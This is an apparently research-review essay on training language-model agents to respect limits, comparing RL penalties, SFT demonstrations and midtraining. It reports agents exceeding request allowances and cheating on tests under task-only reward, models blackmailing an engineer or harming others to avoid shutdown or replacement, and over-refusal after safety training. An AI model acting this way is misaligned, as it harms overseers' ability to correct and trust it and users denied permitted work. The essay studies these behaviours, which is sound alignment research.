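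Another weakness of a fixed penalty is that it deters only the first request over the allowance. An agent loses the same point whether it exceeds its allowance by one request or by eight. Once an agent with a nine-request allowance has made a tenth request, further requests can only raise its score.

### The same job under two allowances

Shen started with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. He trained one version with GRPO on the task score alone, and another on the task score minus 1 for any run that contained a violation. In the main test, each model attempted 24 request-allowance jobs twice under a small allowance and twice under a larger one. The jobs and their scoring were otherwise the same.

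| | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small allowance** | | | |
| Completed safely | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done (0 to 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| **Larger allowance** | | | |
| Lawfully used more than the small allowance | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Work done (0 to 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

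Safe completion means reaching the minimum goal without any violation. All three models reached the goal in every attempt under the small allowance, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from violations.

The penalty raised safe completion by 18.8 percentage points over the untrained model, a large improvement that removed more than two thirds of the violations. The penalized model finished 66.7 points ahead of the model trained on task reward alone, but 47.9 of those points reflect how far training on task reward alone lowered safe completion. The comparison with the untrained model is therefore the better measure of how much avoidance the penalized model learned.

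Under the larger allowance, the penalized model used the extra permission in 45 of 48 attempts, compared with 33 for the untrained model, and did more work. An agent that had only become wary of the outside service would have stayed near the small allowance, just as Yu's agents nearly stopped making payments. The reward probably explains the difference from preference training. Every completed job raised the score, so the highest-scoring compliant strategy was to use as much of the allowance as the work required.

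Training with task reward alone taught the model to exceed its allowance, even though every work order stated the limit. On nine jobs where the untrained model never exceeded its allowance in 36 attempts, the trained model did so in 32 of 36. Mixing in harmless tasks slowed this change but did not prevent it. The rate of profitable violations on the request tasks reached 18.8% when a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, compared with 81.3% when all of them did. With longer training, the rate for the quarter mixture rose to 97.9%. By then the model did all the available work under the larger allowance, so a developer who tested only authorized work would have seen improvement and missed the violations.

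### From new wording to new kinds of rule

Shen then tested the trained models on cases increasingly different from their training. The paper mostly compares the penalized model with the one trained on task reward alone. The next table adds the untrained model's scores, mainly from the paper's appendix. Lower scores are better in the first three rows, and higher scores are better in the last three.

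| Test | Measure | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording and allowance sizes | Profitable violations | 3.5% | 46.9% | 0.3% |
| Separate limit for each account | Profitable violations | 15.6% | 78.1% | 3.1% |
| From reporting tasks to resource tasks | Profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Evidence rules that change midway | Safe completion | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
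| Changing evidence and changing permission | Safe completion | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Approval that creates new duties | Safe completion | Not reported | 27.1% | 62.5% |

The wording test used 24 new jobs, each with two phrasings and several allowances. The untrained model committed few profitable violations, which left little for the penalty to remove, so the way the penalized model adjusted its work is more informative. In the original wording, it completed 31.5% of the work with no allowance, 68.3% with the small one, 88.6% with an intermediate one and 99.5% with the largest. It had evidently learned to adjust its work to the allowance, not just to stop at a familiar number. A single trained model can't establish how reliably the method produces this behavior, but the result is very clear within this family of tasks.

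The per-account test changed the rule by giving each account its own limit, so unused requests on one account did not permit extra requests on another. The penalized model still broke the new rule in 15 of 96 runs, compared with 33 for the untrained model and 78 for the task-only model. Only 3 of those 15 breaches were profitable. The others may be accounting mistakes, since the model had trained only with a single shared total.

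Shen then trained a separate pair of models on reporting tasks alone and tested them on dividing a budget. The penalized model had profitable violations in 27.4% of runs, compared with 45.2% for its task-only counterpart. The untrained model's rate was 32.3%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent transfer between these two quite different kinds of limit is damage from task-only training. The remaining gain is three runs out of 62. The penalized and untrained models each had violations of any kind, profitable or not, in 39 of 62 runs. Results were similar on an earlier set of budget tasks, with violations in 27 of 48 runs for the penalized model and 29 for the untrained one.

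Learning to report honestly therefore did little or nothing to make the model respect budgets. The penalty did clearly stop the habit of taking shortcuts from spreading to the new tasks. That matters to a developer who is going to train on task reward anyway, but stopping a bad habit from spreading is different from teaching a limit that generalizes.

The reporting tasks may have been a poor source of practice. The untrained model broke a rule in only 1 of 48 runs on them, so there was almost nothing to penalize at the start of training. After training on task reward alone, the model broke a rule in all 48 runs. The penalized model had no violations, so the penalty here preserved good behavior that was already there, but the model's score for repair work under wide permission fell from 0.926 before training to 0.813.

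### Changing evidence and new duties

Transfer in the opposite direction worked much better. Shen gave release workflows to the models trained on resource tasks. In these workflows, the agent completes some computations, corrects a piece of software and publishes it with a valid report and approval. Partway through, the owner changes the validation rule or the terms of approval, so the report or approval is out of date even though the software is still correct.

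In one pair of runs, both models finished all the work before the owner replaced validation rule 2 with rule 3 and withdrew the old approval. The task-only model then published with the withdrawn approval, while the penalized model produced a new report and obtained a new approval before publishing.

Over 32 such tasks, the penalized model completed 89.1% of runs safely, 21.9 percentage points more than the untrained model. The penalized model did learn avoidance on one kind of limit and apply it to another. This avoidance also held when Shen moved the workflow to other settings and renamed the tools. The table shows safe completions out of 48.

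| Setting | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 37 | 25 | 42 |
| Financial settlement | 27 | 16 | 40 |
| Manufacturing | 28 | 17 | 40 |
| Public services | 13 | 16 | 22 |

The penalized model beat the untrained one in all four settings, though it still failed more than half the time in public services. The test where an approval creates new duties is based on that setting. When the agent asks for approval, the reply changes both the evidence rule and the commitment the agent must meet before publishing. Safe completion was 62.5% with the penalty and 27.1% with task reward alone. Without a score for the untrained model, we can't tell how much of that 35-point gap is learned avoidance. Task-only training slightly improved on the untrained model in the simpler public-services workflow, so it would be wrong to assume that most of the gap is damage from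 that training.

### Violations that pay persist longer

Most violations in the changing-evidence tasks did not raise the agent's score. Publishing with an old report saves a few steps but usually scores lower than a careful compliant run could. These tasks mainly test whether an agent notices that a rule has changed. The next table separates violations by whether they raised the score and gives the number of each with task reward alone and then with the penalty.

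| Workflow | Runs | Profitable violations | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence | 64 | 6 → 2 | 24 → 5 |
| Changing evidence and permission | 64 | 20 → 17 | 15 → 11 |
| Approval that creates new duties | 48 | 15 → 10 | 20 → 8 |

Across the three workflows, unprofitable violations fell 59%, from 59 to 24, and profitable ones fell 29%, from 41 to 29. The middle row is the most worrying because profitable violations barely declined. Its workflow adds a permission to use an outside vendor, which the owner revokes and later restores with a different allowance and scope. The models had trained on request allowances, so part of this limit should have been familiar.

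On new jobs of the kind used in training, by contrast, the penalty cut profitable violations from 135 to 1 in 288 runs, so the model could turn down an unauthorized advantage in a familiar setting. Its attention to current rules seems to have carried over to new workflows better than its tendency to give up reward. The counts are small and each condition has only one trained model, so this pattern needs to be tested again.

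Shen also tested the models trained on resource tasks on BaitBench, an outside benchmark in which an agent builds a prediction program and must not use the test answers. The untrained, task-only and penalized models each made 64 attempts. The paper describes two runs in which the task-only model used the forbidden answers. In one, it left them in the program's input data, and the prediction error fell almost to zero. The paper gives no violation rate for any of the three models, so these results don't show whether the penalty helps in a new domain.

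### Repairing a model that already violates limits

The penalty was much less effective on a model that had already learned to take shortcuts. Shen continued training a task-only model in two ways, with and without the penalty. These are the numbers of runs with any violation, out of 48.

| Task | Continued without penalty | Continued with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a budget | 43 | 31 |
| Request allowance | 44 | 34 |
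| Budget task in a workshop setting | 46 | 35 |

The penalty reduced skill little. Authorized work on the request tasks scored 0.995 with the penalty and 1.000 without it, and on the budget tasks it scored 0.767 with the penalty and 0.661 without it. But the repaired model still broke the limit in at least about two thirds of runs. In the paired request test, a model trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in 4 of 48 runs.

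A plausible explanation is that GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If a model violates the limit in 11 of 12 attempts, roughly the rate for request allowances without the penalty, about half of all groups of eight contain no compliant attempt. Every attempt in such a group loses the same point, so the penalty cancels out. Only the work score then separates the attempts, so training meant to repair the model would instead teach it to exceed the limit in whatever way gets the most work done.

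Longer training might still finish restoring compliance, since RL strongly reinforces each compliant attempt that does appear. A developer would do better to include the penalty from the start. The order of training matters because RL struggles to restore a behavior that the model has nearly stopped producing, as with the navigation models that Chu and colleagues overtrained on compass directions.

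### Rewarding a prescribed procedure

Elkoussy and Perez rewarded the model for following rules instead of penalizing it for breaking them. Their tasks describe a sequence of steps, such as calling one tool to get a number and choosing the next tool based on the result. A program checks each run against weighted rules on order, branching and the number of calls. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the run satisfies, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% of runs were free of violations.

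The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 300 short examples built from 15 patterns. Half of the reward came from compliance and a quarter from the correct answer.

| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Unseen patterns | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Trained patterns, new tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Longer task with no counterpart in training | 0.606 | 0.724 |

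All these gains are measured against the untrained model, so they can't come from a damaged baseline. The last row is the most impressive, because the task requires exploring a network with tools that appeared in none of the training patterns. But compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560 on a pattern with one loop inside another, and from 0.707 to 0.505 on one that filters items before processing them. These two results are based on 7 and 18 examples, respectively. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the first drop to the untrained model having passed with very short runs that never executed the loop.

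This is good evidence that RL can teach a model to follow unfamiliar instructions in order, but it is little evidence of whether the model would still follow them when breaking them earned more reward. The correct answer depends on the steps, so an agent that follows the procedure also earns more reward for its answer. Because accuracy rose along with compliance, it is hard to tell whether the model came to respect the rules more or became better at carrying them out.

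The remaining quarter of the reward measures how closely the agent's calls match a reference run. This also complicates any comparison between RL and demonstrations, because the agent makes its own attempts but is partly rewarded for resembling a demonstration. Elkoussy and Perez did not train a model by SFT on the same reference runs, which would have been an easy and useful comparison.

### A graded penalty on an outside test

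In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained the same Qwen3.5-4B model to use no more authority than a task needs. They measured how far each run exceeded the task's requirements in six respects, including what it changed, which secrets it read and how long its effects lasted. The penalty grows with the excess, so an agent that has gone slightly too far still loses more reward by going further. Training used 1,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each and no SFT.

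After training, safe success, which requires finishing the task without excess authority, rose from 64.4% to 98.5% on new tasks. Most of the gain came from finishing more tasks. Runs that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%, which accounts for less than 4 of the 34 points. On types of task left out of training, the model succeeded safely in all 1,020 runs, compared with 689 before training. It also never took the bait in tasks that contained it, compared with 79 attempts before training.

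Results were less favorable on ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark that Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built from 544 scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. It gives an agent three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can do the job, but the narrow ones may fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error. The benchmark counts how often the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

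| | Usual prompt | Prompt states the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| Trained by Tu and Tu | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 more tasks, half in the benchmark's style | 38.0% | 26.7% |

On unfamiliar tasks, training on the original tasks helped only when the prompt stated the rule, and then only modestly. Larger gains required training on similar tasks. On familiar tasks, the trained model hardly needed the reminder, since its safe success rate stayed above 97% with a one-line prompt. Shen's work orders always state the limits, so the transfer in that study may also depend on stating them. A test that left some limits for the agent to infer would show how much.

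Tu and Tu also trained the model three times with different random seeds. The three runs had safe success rates of 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% on a smaller set of tasks, and the results above come from the best run. Shen reports one trained model for each condition. If Shen's training varied as much, the 14-point gain over the untrained model in the workflow with changing evidence and permission could be mostly due to chance, but the main result for request allowances would probably still hold.

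### The missing comparison with demonstrations

Shen compared RL with a penalty to RL without one and did not train any model on demonstrations, so the experiments can't show whether imitating compliant runs would have worked as well.

Li and Shi come closer to combining the methods. Their agents lose reward for each forbidden action, gain some for the corresponding permitted one, and earn the usual reward for finishing the task. On a benchmark of real shell commands, agents trained this way took 0.66 destructive actions per run, compared with 3.71 for agents rewarded only for the outcome. Both succeeded about 10% of the time, and the penalized agents took roughly three times as many productive actions, so they hadn't just become passive. But Li and Shi trained new agents for that benchmark, so while their result shows that the method works in another environment, it doesn't show that an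 agent carries a learned limit from one environment to another.

The full method also starts with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behavior. One experiment shows why. An agent had to write to a protected file, which required reading an access file and requesting permission first. If it skipped either step, the software reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, and every version of RL without demonstrations failed completely. Adding one demonstration led to perfect performance on new instances. The agent gains nothing by skipping the permission step, so the task tests discovery rather than restraint. The result still supports the idea that demonstrations might help repair a model that almost never complies.

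A demonstration condition for Shen's tasks would be fairly easy to build. The untrained model already completes 72.9% of the restricted request jobs safely, so a developer could collect its compliant runs with the existing violation check, much as Yu did with a policy checker, and train on them by SFT. The developer should keep the compliant runs that did the most work, because average runs would teach the model to do only an average amount. The training set should also pair each restricted run with one that uses a larger allowance for the same job. Otherwise the model could learn to use the same amount whatever its allowance, as the puzzle models learned fixed commands.

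The tasks, number of attempts and amount of training should match the RL run, with several seeds for each method. One version of SFT should use runs collected once, and another should collect new runs as the model changes, since Chen and colleagues found that this affects how much a model forgets. Adding DPO on pairs of compliant and violating runs would help separate the value of labelled violations from that of fresh attempts. Shen also has a compliant reference run for each task, which would be a convenient demonstration from outside the model. However, these runs are only guaranteed to reach the basic goal, so they might teach an agent to do less than it is authorized to do.

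A test of SFT on compliant runs should use the untrained model as its baseline. Comparing the SFT model with the task-only RL model would make SFT look better than it is, because SFT on compliant runs never rewards a violation and so would probably avoid most of the damage that task-only RL caused. To match the model trained with the penalty, the SFT model would have to raise safe completion above 72.9% under the small allowance and authorized work well above 0.834 under the larger one. If it matched the penalized model's violation rate but did less work, RL's advantage over SFT would be more in skill than in restraint.

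The most informative tests would use the workflows where violations brought an advantage and persisted despite the penalty, along with versions of the same jobs in which violations bring no advantage. The repair experiment should also include a condition with demonstrations of compliance, because half of the groups in that training may have contained no compliant attempt for RL to reinforce. Even a few demonstrations would supply some.

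## Demonstrations and rewards for good conduct at Anthropic and OpenAI

None of Shen's models learned restraint from demonstrations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried using demonstrations to prevent a different kind of misconduct. In 2025 its researchers showed that leading models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios to prevent their shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained Claude models out of such behavior, mostly by SFT. A month later, OpenAI researchers reported broad gains in good conduct from RL.

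Both results suggest that the content and variety of training matter more than whether it uses demonstrations or rewards, but the evidence for this is weaker than the size of the gains suggests. Neither company published figures comparing the two methods on the same task, and an outside experiment that compared them found a large difference.

### Ten thousand examples of declining

Anthropic's tests are honeypots, scenarios that offer a model a tempting way to misbehave. The model's instructions give it a goal, and it finds that it could advance that goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one blackmail scenario, it reads in a company's emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Misbehaving would give the model something like an unauthorized advantage, but the limit it would break is mostly one of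 ordinary ethics, not an allowance written in a work order.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three kinds of honeypot. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to lower this rate with SFT on examples of good conduct. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, collected the model's responses, and used a second model to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%.

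This is rejection sampling, and as in Yu's experiment, imitating compliant runs helped only a little. A plausible reason is that Claude already declined most of the time, so the demonstrations mostly repeated what it would have done anyway.

Next, the researchers changed how the model wrote its responses by adding a paragraph to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) while collecting them. They removed the paragraph before training. The best version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to people. They again kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined. The misbehavior rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger training set.

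| SFT data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, written under added instructions | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, with rewritten responses | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the rewriting | Not stated | 19% |

The action was the same in both sets of about 30 million tokens, so the difference must come from the rest of the response. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the assistant's reasons, since the second set contained more active discussion of ethics and values. In one example, the assistant lists its obligations before refusing to falsify performance data. But the assistant also gave reasons in the plainer set, where it once refused to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its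 integrity. The two sets differed in how much ethical reasoning they contained, and probably also in how far the responses were from the model's usual ones. Training on less familiar responses changes a model more, regardless of their content, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The researchers also tried keeping the responses that scored highest with a preference model, the model that supplies the reward when Anthropic trains with human feedback. This worked even worse than using the judge. They believe the preference model of the time was bad at recognizing good behavior in these situations. RL on the same scores would probably have had the same weakness.

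### Advising someone else

Low scores on honeypots are less impressive when the training scenarios are near-copies of the test. Training on near-copies did not improve results on a broader automated assessment of misconduct that Kutasov and colleagues ran. They add that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the automated assessment is better evidence than the comparison between them.

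The "difficult advice" set gave a much better result. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In a randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid must get human approval before any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the architect asks how far to raise the threshold. The assistant declines to name a number, explains why the grid's own staff and regulators should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

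Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on the 85-million-token honeypot set, and better on the broader assessment. The model had been trained to explain to other people why they should respect a limit, and it then respected limits itself while using tools. When tested in a blackmail scenario after this training, it considered five options, rejected using the affair, and accepted the shutdown because the company's leadership had approved it.

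The topic of the conversations explains little of the improvement. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote the response in each finished transcript using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Rewriting the users' messages mattered far less, since the rate was 2% without it. Claude Sonnet 4 itself did the rewriting, so the improvement did not require a stronger teacher model.

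The rewriting also complicates the comparison between advice and honeypots because, as Kutasov and colleagues describe it, the honeypot responses did not go through the same process. Some of the apparent advantage of advice, including its 28-fold advantage in size, may therefore come from more careful writing. Rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way would show how much.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that the same recipe, SFT on difficult-advice conversations, brought Gemini 3 Flash mild to significant improvements on four tests unlike the training data. One of them measures whether an agent breaks constraints to reach its objectives under strong performance incentives, which is close to the question of unauthorized advantages.

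The Google researchers also saw over-avoidance when they trained the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Every training example was reasonable by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". In some runs the model became worse at using tools, because the advice data contained no tool calls. An agent that can't use its tools may seem to be refusing to break a rule, so a test of restraint also has to check that the agent was able to break it.

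### What a stated reason adds

A much simpler experiment helps separate the effect of reasons from the effect of other changes in the text. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to math questions in a box, then tested whether it still used a box when asked about other subjects, such as gifts or technical problems.

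After training on the examples alone, the model boxed its final answer in 10.3% of responses. The figure rose to 94.5% when each training response began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer. The habit spread just as widely when the researchers excluded the boxed answer itself from the training loss, so that the model learned only from the text around it.

That sentence states a policy without giving a reason for it, which suggests that part of the benefit in Anthropic's data could come from stating the rule in general terms, so that the model does not have to infer its scope from examples. A model could draw many conclusions from seeing a hundred agents decline to sabotage a rival, but the rule "I do not deceive people to reach my goals" applies well beyond sabotage.

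As a control, De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the policy with a sentence that had nothing to do with boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model then boxed 62.5% of its answers to other questions. With other filler sentences, the figure was as low as 21.5%. Irrelevant sentences therefore produced between about an eighth and three fifths of the gain, and the researchers don't know why. Anthropic's experiments had no comparable control, such as added text of the same length on another subject, so their 3% should not be credited to moral reasoning alone.

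De la Fuente and Conmy also tested whether it matters which model writes the explanations. They trained a small Qwen model to show concern for animals, or to argue for its own continued operation, using explanations rewritten either by GPT-4.1 or by the Qwen model itself. The Qwen model's own versions preserved more of its accuracy on graduate-level science questions, but GPT-4.1's versions produced a stronger trait. Training a model on its own responses can therefore protect its old abilities but make the new behavior weaker. This result also fits the suspicion that unfamiliar text accounts for some of the effect in Anthropic's data.

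### Same demonstrations, different lessons

Even correct demonstrations can leave their purpose unclear. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on the same chats, in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After the chat training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

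Midtraining is the stage between a model's initial training on general text and its training as an assistant. Li and colleagues used it to teach models a specification, a document describing intended conduct, before SFT on conversations that followed it. They then tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and could prevent it by doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of cases at the start, 48% after SFT on demonstrations with written-out reasoning, and 5% after midtraining followed by SFT. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 54%, 14% and 7%. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without midtraining, so midtraining may mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

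Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than making them more detailed. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, split them into many subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behavior compared with the bare rules. The explanations were better than the subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. This is the best evidence here that reasons themselves help, since the amount of training text was the same. It also suggests a partial answer to the worry that written-out reasoning helps a model justify breaking a limit.

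The effect of documents can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a fictional task in which a dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a charter that ranks crews by qualifications and recent workload, or hire the cheapest crews. The researchers trained models on documents about one of these policies, then used SFT on 8,192 demonstrations in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies conflicted in later tests, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

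Replacing 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favored the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The replacement resembles a realistic accident, in which a few violations slip into a large set of good examples.

Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's choice cost. As the difference grew, the model trained without conflicting examples kept following the charter, while the contaminated model followed it less and less often. A developer who tested the contaminated model only where the charter's choice cost little more would overestimate how reliably it follows the charter.

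Models followed rules less reliably when no demonstration covered them, although explaining the rules in documents helped. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never decided a choice in the demonstrations. The documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model. Every model followed the demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. The documents helped less when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses and left only descriptions.

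Evidence also conflicts on whether the effect of training on documents lasts. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues reduced one blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and found that the advantage survived a later stage of RL. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, fictional scenarios about AI systems that choose well had effects that mostly disappeared after further training on reasoning, and they made no overall difference in tests with agents. The two studies used different documents and different RL rewards. Anthropic rewarded harmless conduct, while OpenAI rewarded math, code and other reasoning tasks, and the effect of the documents probably lasts longer when later rewards support it.

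Later SFT can also erode good conduct. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model from Li and colleagues' work and trained it further on harmless, unrelated examples. Its good conduct eroded, but its general ability did not. The good conduct lasted better if the model had trained on documents first, or if the researchers had mixed in the unrelated examples from the start.

### Rewarding good conduct in ordinary conversations

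OpenAI's main evidence comes from RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated conversations that each test one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations cover twelve areas, including health, law and engineering. In one, a director wants the status lights on warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require new software on robots that are in use. Each conversation has its own scoring criteria, which in this case favor the least risky plan. That plan is to try a workaround first or update only a few robots that are charging, with a way to reverse the change.

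Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two models with the same amount of RL. One model trained only on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks, and for the other, the trait conversations replaced 5% of that mixture. They did not train either model on documents about good conduct beforehand, so the gains did not depend on a midtraining stage like Anthropic's.

The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on coding tasks, harmful actions by agents, and medical advice. On the 16 evaluations with data from real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was 3.6 points.

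In a harder test of breadth, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, none of them about health. The table shows four, and higher scores mean better conduct.

| Evaluation | Standard RL | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
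| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The first row is the most relevant to whether models respect limits. The coding tasks have no honest solution, so a model can pass the tests only by cheating. Rewarding honest and careful medical conversations greatly improved behavior on these tasks, even though training and evaluation differed far more than in any of Shen's experiments. The score of 0.400 is still poor, and the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

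The study's best control was a third model trained on the same trait conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. On ten representative evaluations, it did no better than the model trained with standard RL, while the model with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. Exposure to difficult situations produced no improvement by itself. Similarly, at Anthropic, the difficult-advice prompts had almost no effect until Claude had rewritten the responses.

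These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, standard RL can itself teach a model to cheat, as it did in Shen's task-only models, so part of the gap may be bad habits that the trait data prevented. Second, the error bars reflect differences between test samples, not between repeated training runs. Some of the differences between the two models may be chance variation between runs, which was large in Tu and Tu's experiment. The trait model's 7.1-point lead on a software engineering benchmark may be one example, since it is a surprisingly large benefit from replacing 5% of the training data with conversations about conduct.

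### Refusals and resistance to later harm

The trait model also refused more often. Refusals and partial refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the evaluations of conduct and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Some of the extra refusals were appropriate, since many of the evaluations invite harmful behavior.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused. The trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. That rules out refusal as the main explanation, but the comparison excludes the cases where the trait model might have been too cautious. Matched pairs of permitted and forbidden tasks, like those Yang and colleagues built, would measure over-avoidance better.

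The researchers then tried to undo the good conduct with a prompt that pushed the models toward bad medical advice. The standard model's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.251, and the trait model's fell by 0.119. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models equally, so the trait model had not simply stopped responding to instructions.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also used SFT to train models on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The trait model's score for general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. The other model in this test had not been through any RL, so the difference could come from the trait conversations or from a long period of any RL, as they acknowledge. The test with harmful prompts used the proper baseline, so it is stronger evidence that the trait conversations themselves made a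 difference.

Neither test shows that RL makes good conduct more durable than SFT would, because no model in the study learned the traits from demonstrations. The researchers could add that comparison fairly easily by using rejection sampling with the same conversations and scoring criteria, while leaving the other 95% of training unchanged.

### Does the training method matter less than the content?

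Kutasov and colleagues come closest to saying that the method doesn't matter. They write that they used SFT in most experiments because it was faster, and that using the same prompts in RL, with suitable rewards, had "similar effects". They give no figures, so readers can't tell whether the RL models reached 1% or 10%, or how they did on the broader assessment. The condition that the rewards be suitable also matters a great deal, given how badly the preference model chose demonstrations.

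The Google DeepMind researchers tried a variant of DPO on data similar to their advice conversations. Each preferred response showed the wanted trait, and the rejected one came from the model without instructions about the trait. This sometimes worked slightly better than SFT, but training was harder to keep stable. The result is some evidence against a large benefit from negative examples of this kind. However, the rejected responses were ordinary ones, whereas Yu's contained labelled violations. The model also generates no new responses during this form of DPO training, so the test is weak evidence about RL.

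Anthropic's evidence on variety comes from RL alone. Almost all of its earlier safety training had consisted of chats, which had not prepared the models for work with tools. The researchers took RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. Although the tools were never useful for the task, scores on the honeypots improved faster, by an amount the researchers call small but significant. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, it's unclear which helped. The puzzle experiments had shown that varied prompts could make SFT generalize, so variety seems to help with either method.

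Baines and colleagues directly compared SFT with RL, a comparison the companies did not publish. They trained a Gemma model by SFT or by GRPO on the dispatcher task, in which following the charter and hiring the cheapest crew led to the same choice throughout training. After SFT, documents about the charter raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34% over a control model. After RL without written-out reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheaper crew.

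A possible explanation is that the reward did not distinguish between the two policies. Comparing prices is easier than applying a charter with several tie-breaking rules, especially when the model cannot reason first. Comparing prices would then have succeeded more often early in training and displaced the other policy. When the model could reason first, the charter documents had a moderate effect before RL that shrank slightly during RL. In some of those runs, the model recited parts of the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

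This experiment covers one fictional task, and Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition. Still, SFT and RL clearly produced different results with the same documents and the same kind of task. This suggests that the method matters most when the training leaves the intended rule open. OpenAI's scoring criteria and Anthropic's rewritten responses both specify good conduct in detail, which may be why each company got good results with its own method. A limit on a computing allowance is often less well specified, because a reward for finished work does not indicate why the agent stopped at nine requests.

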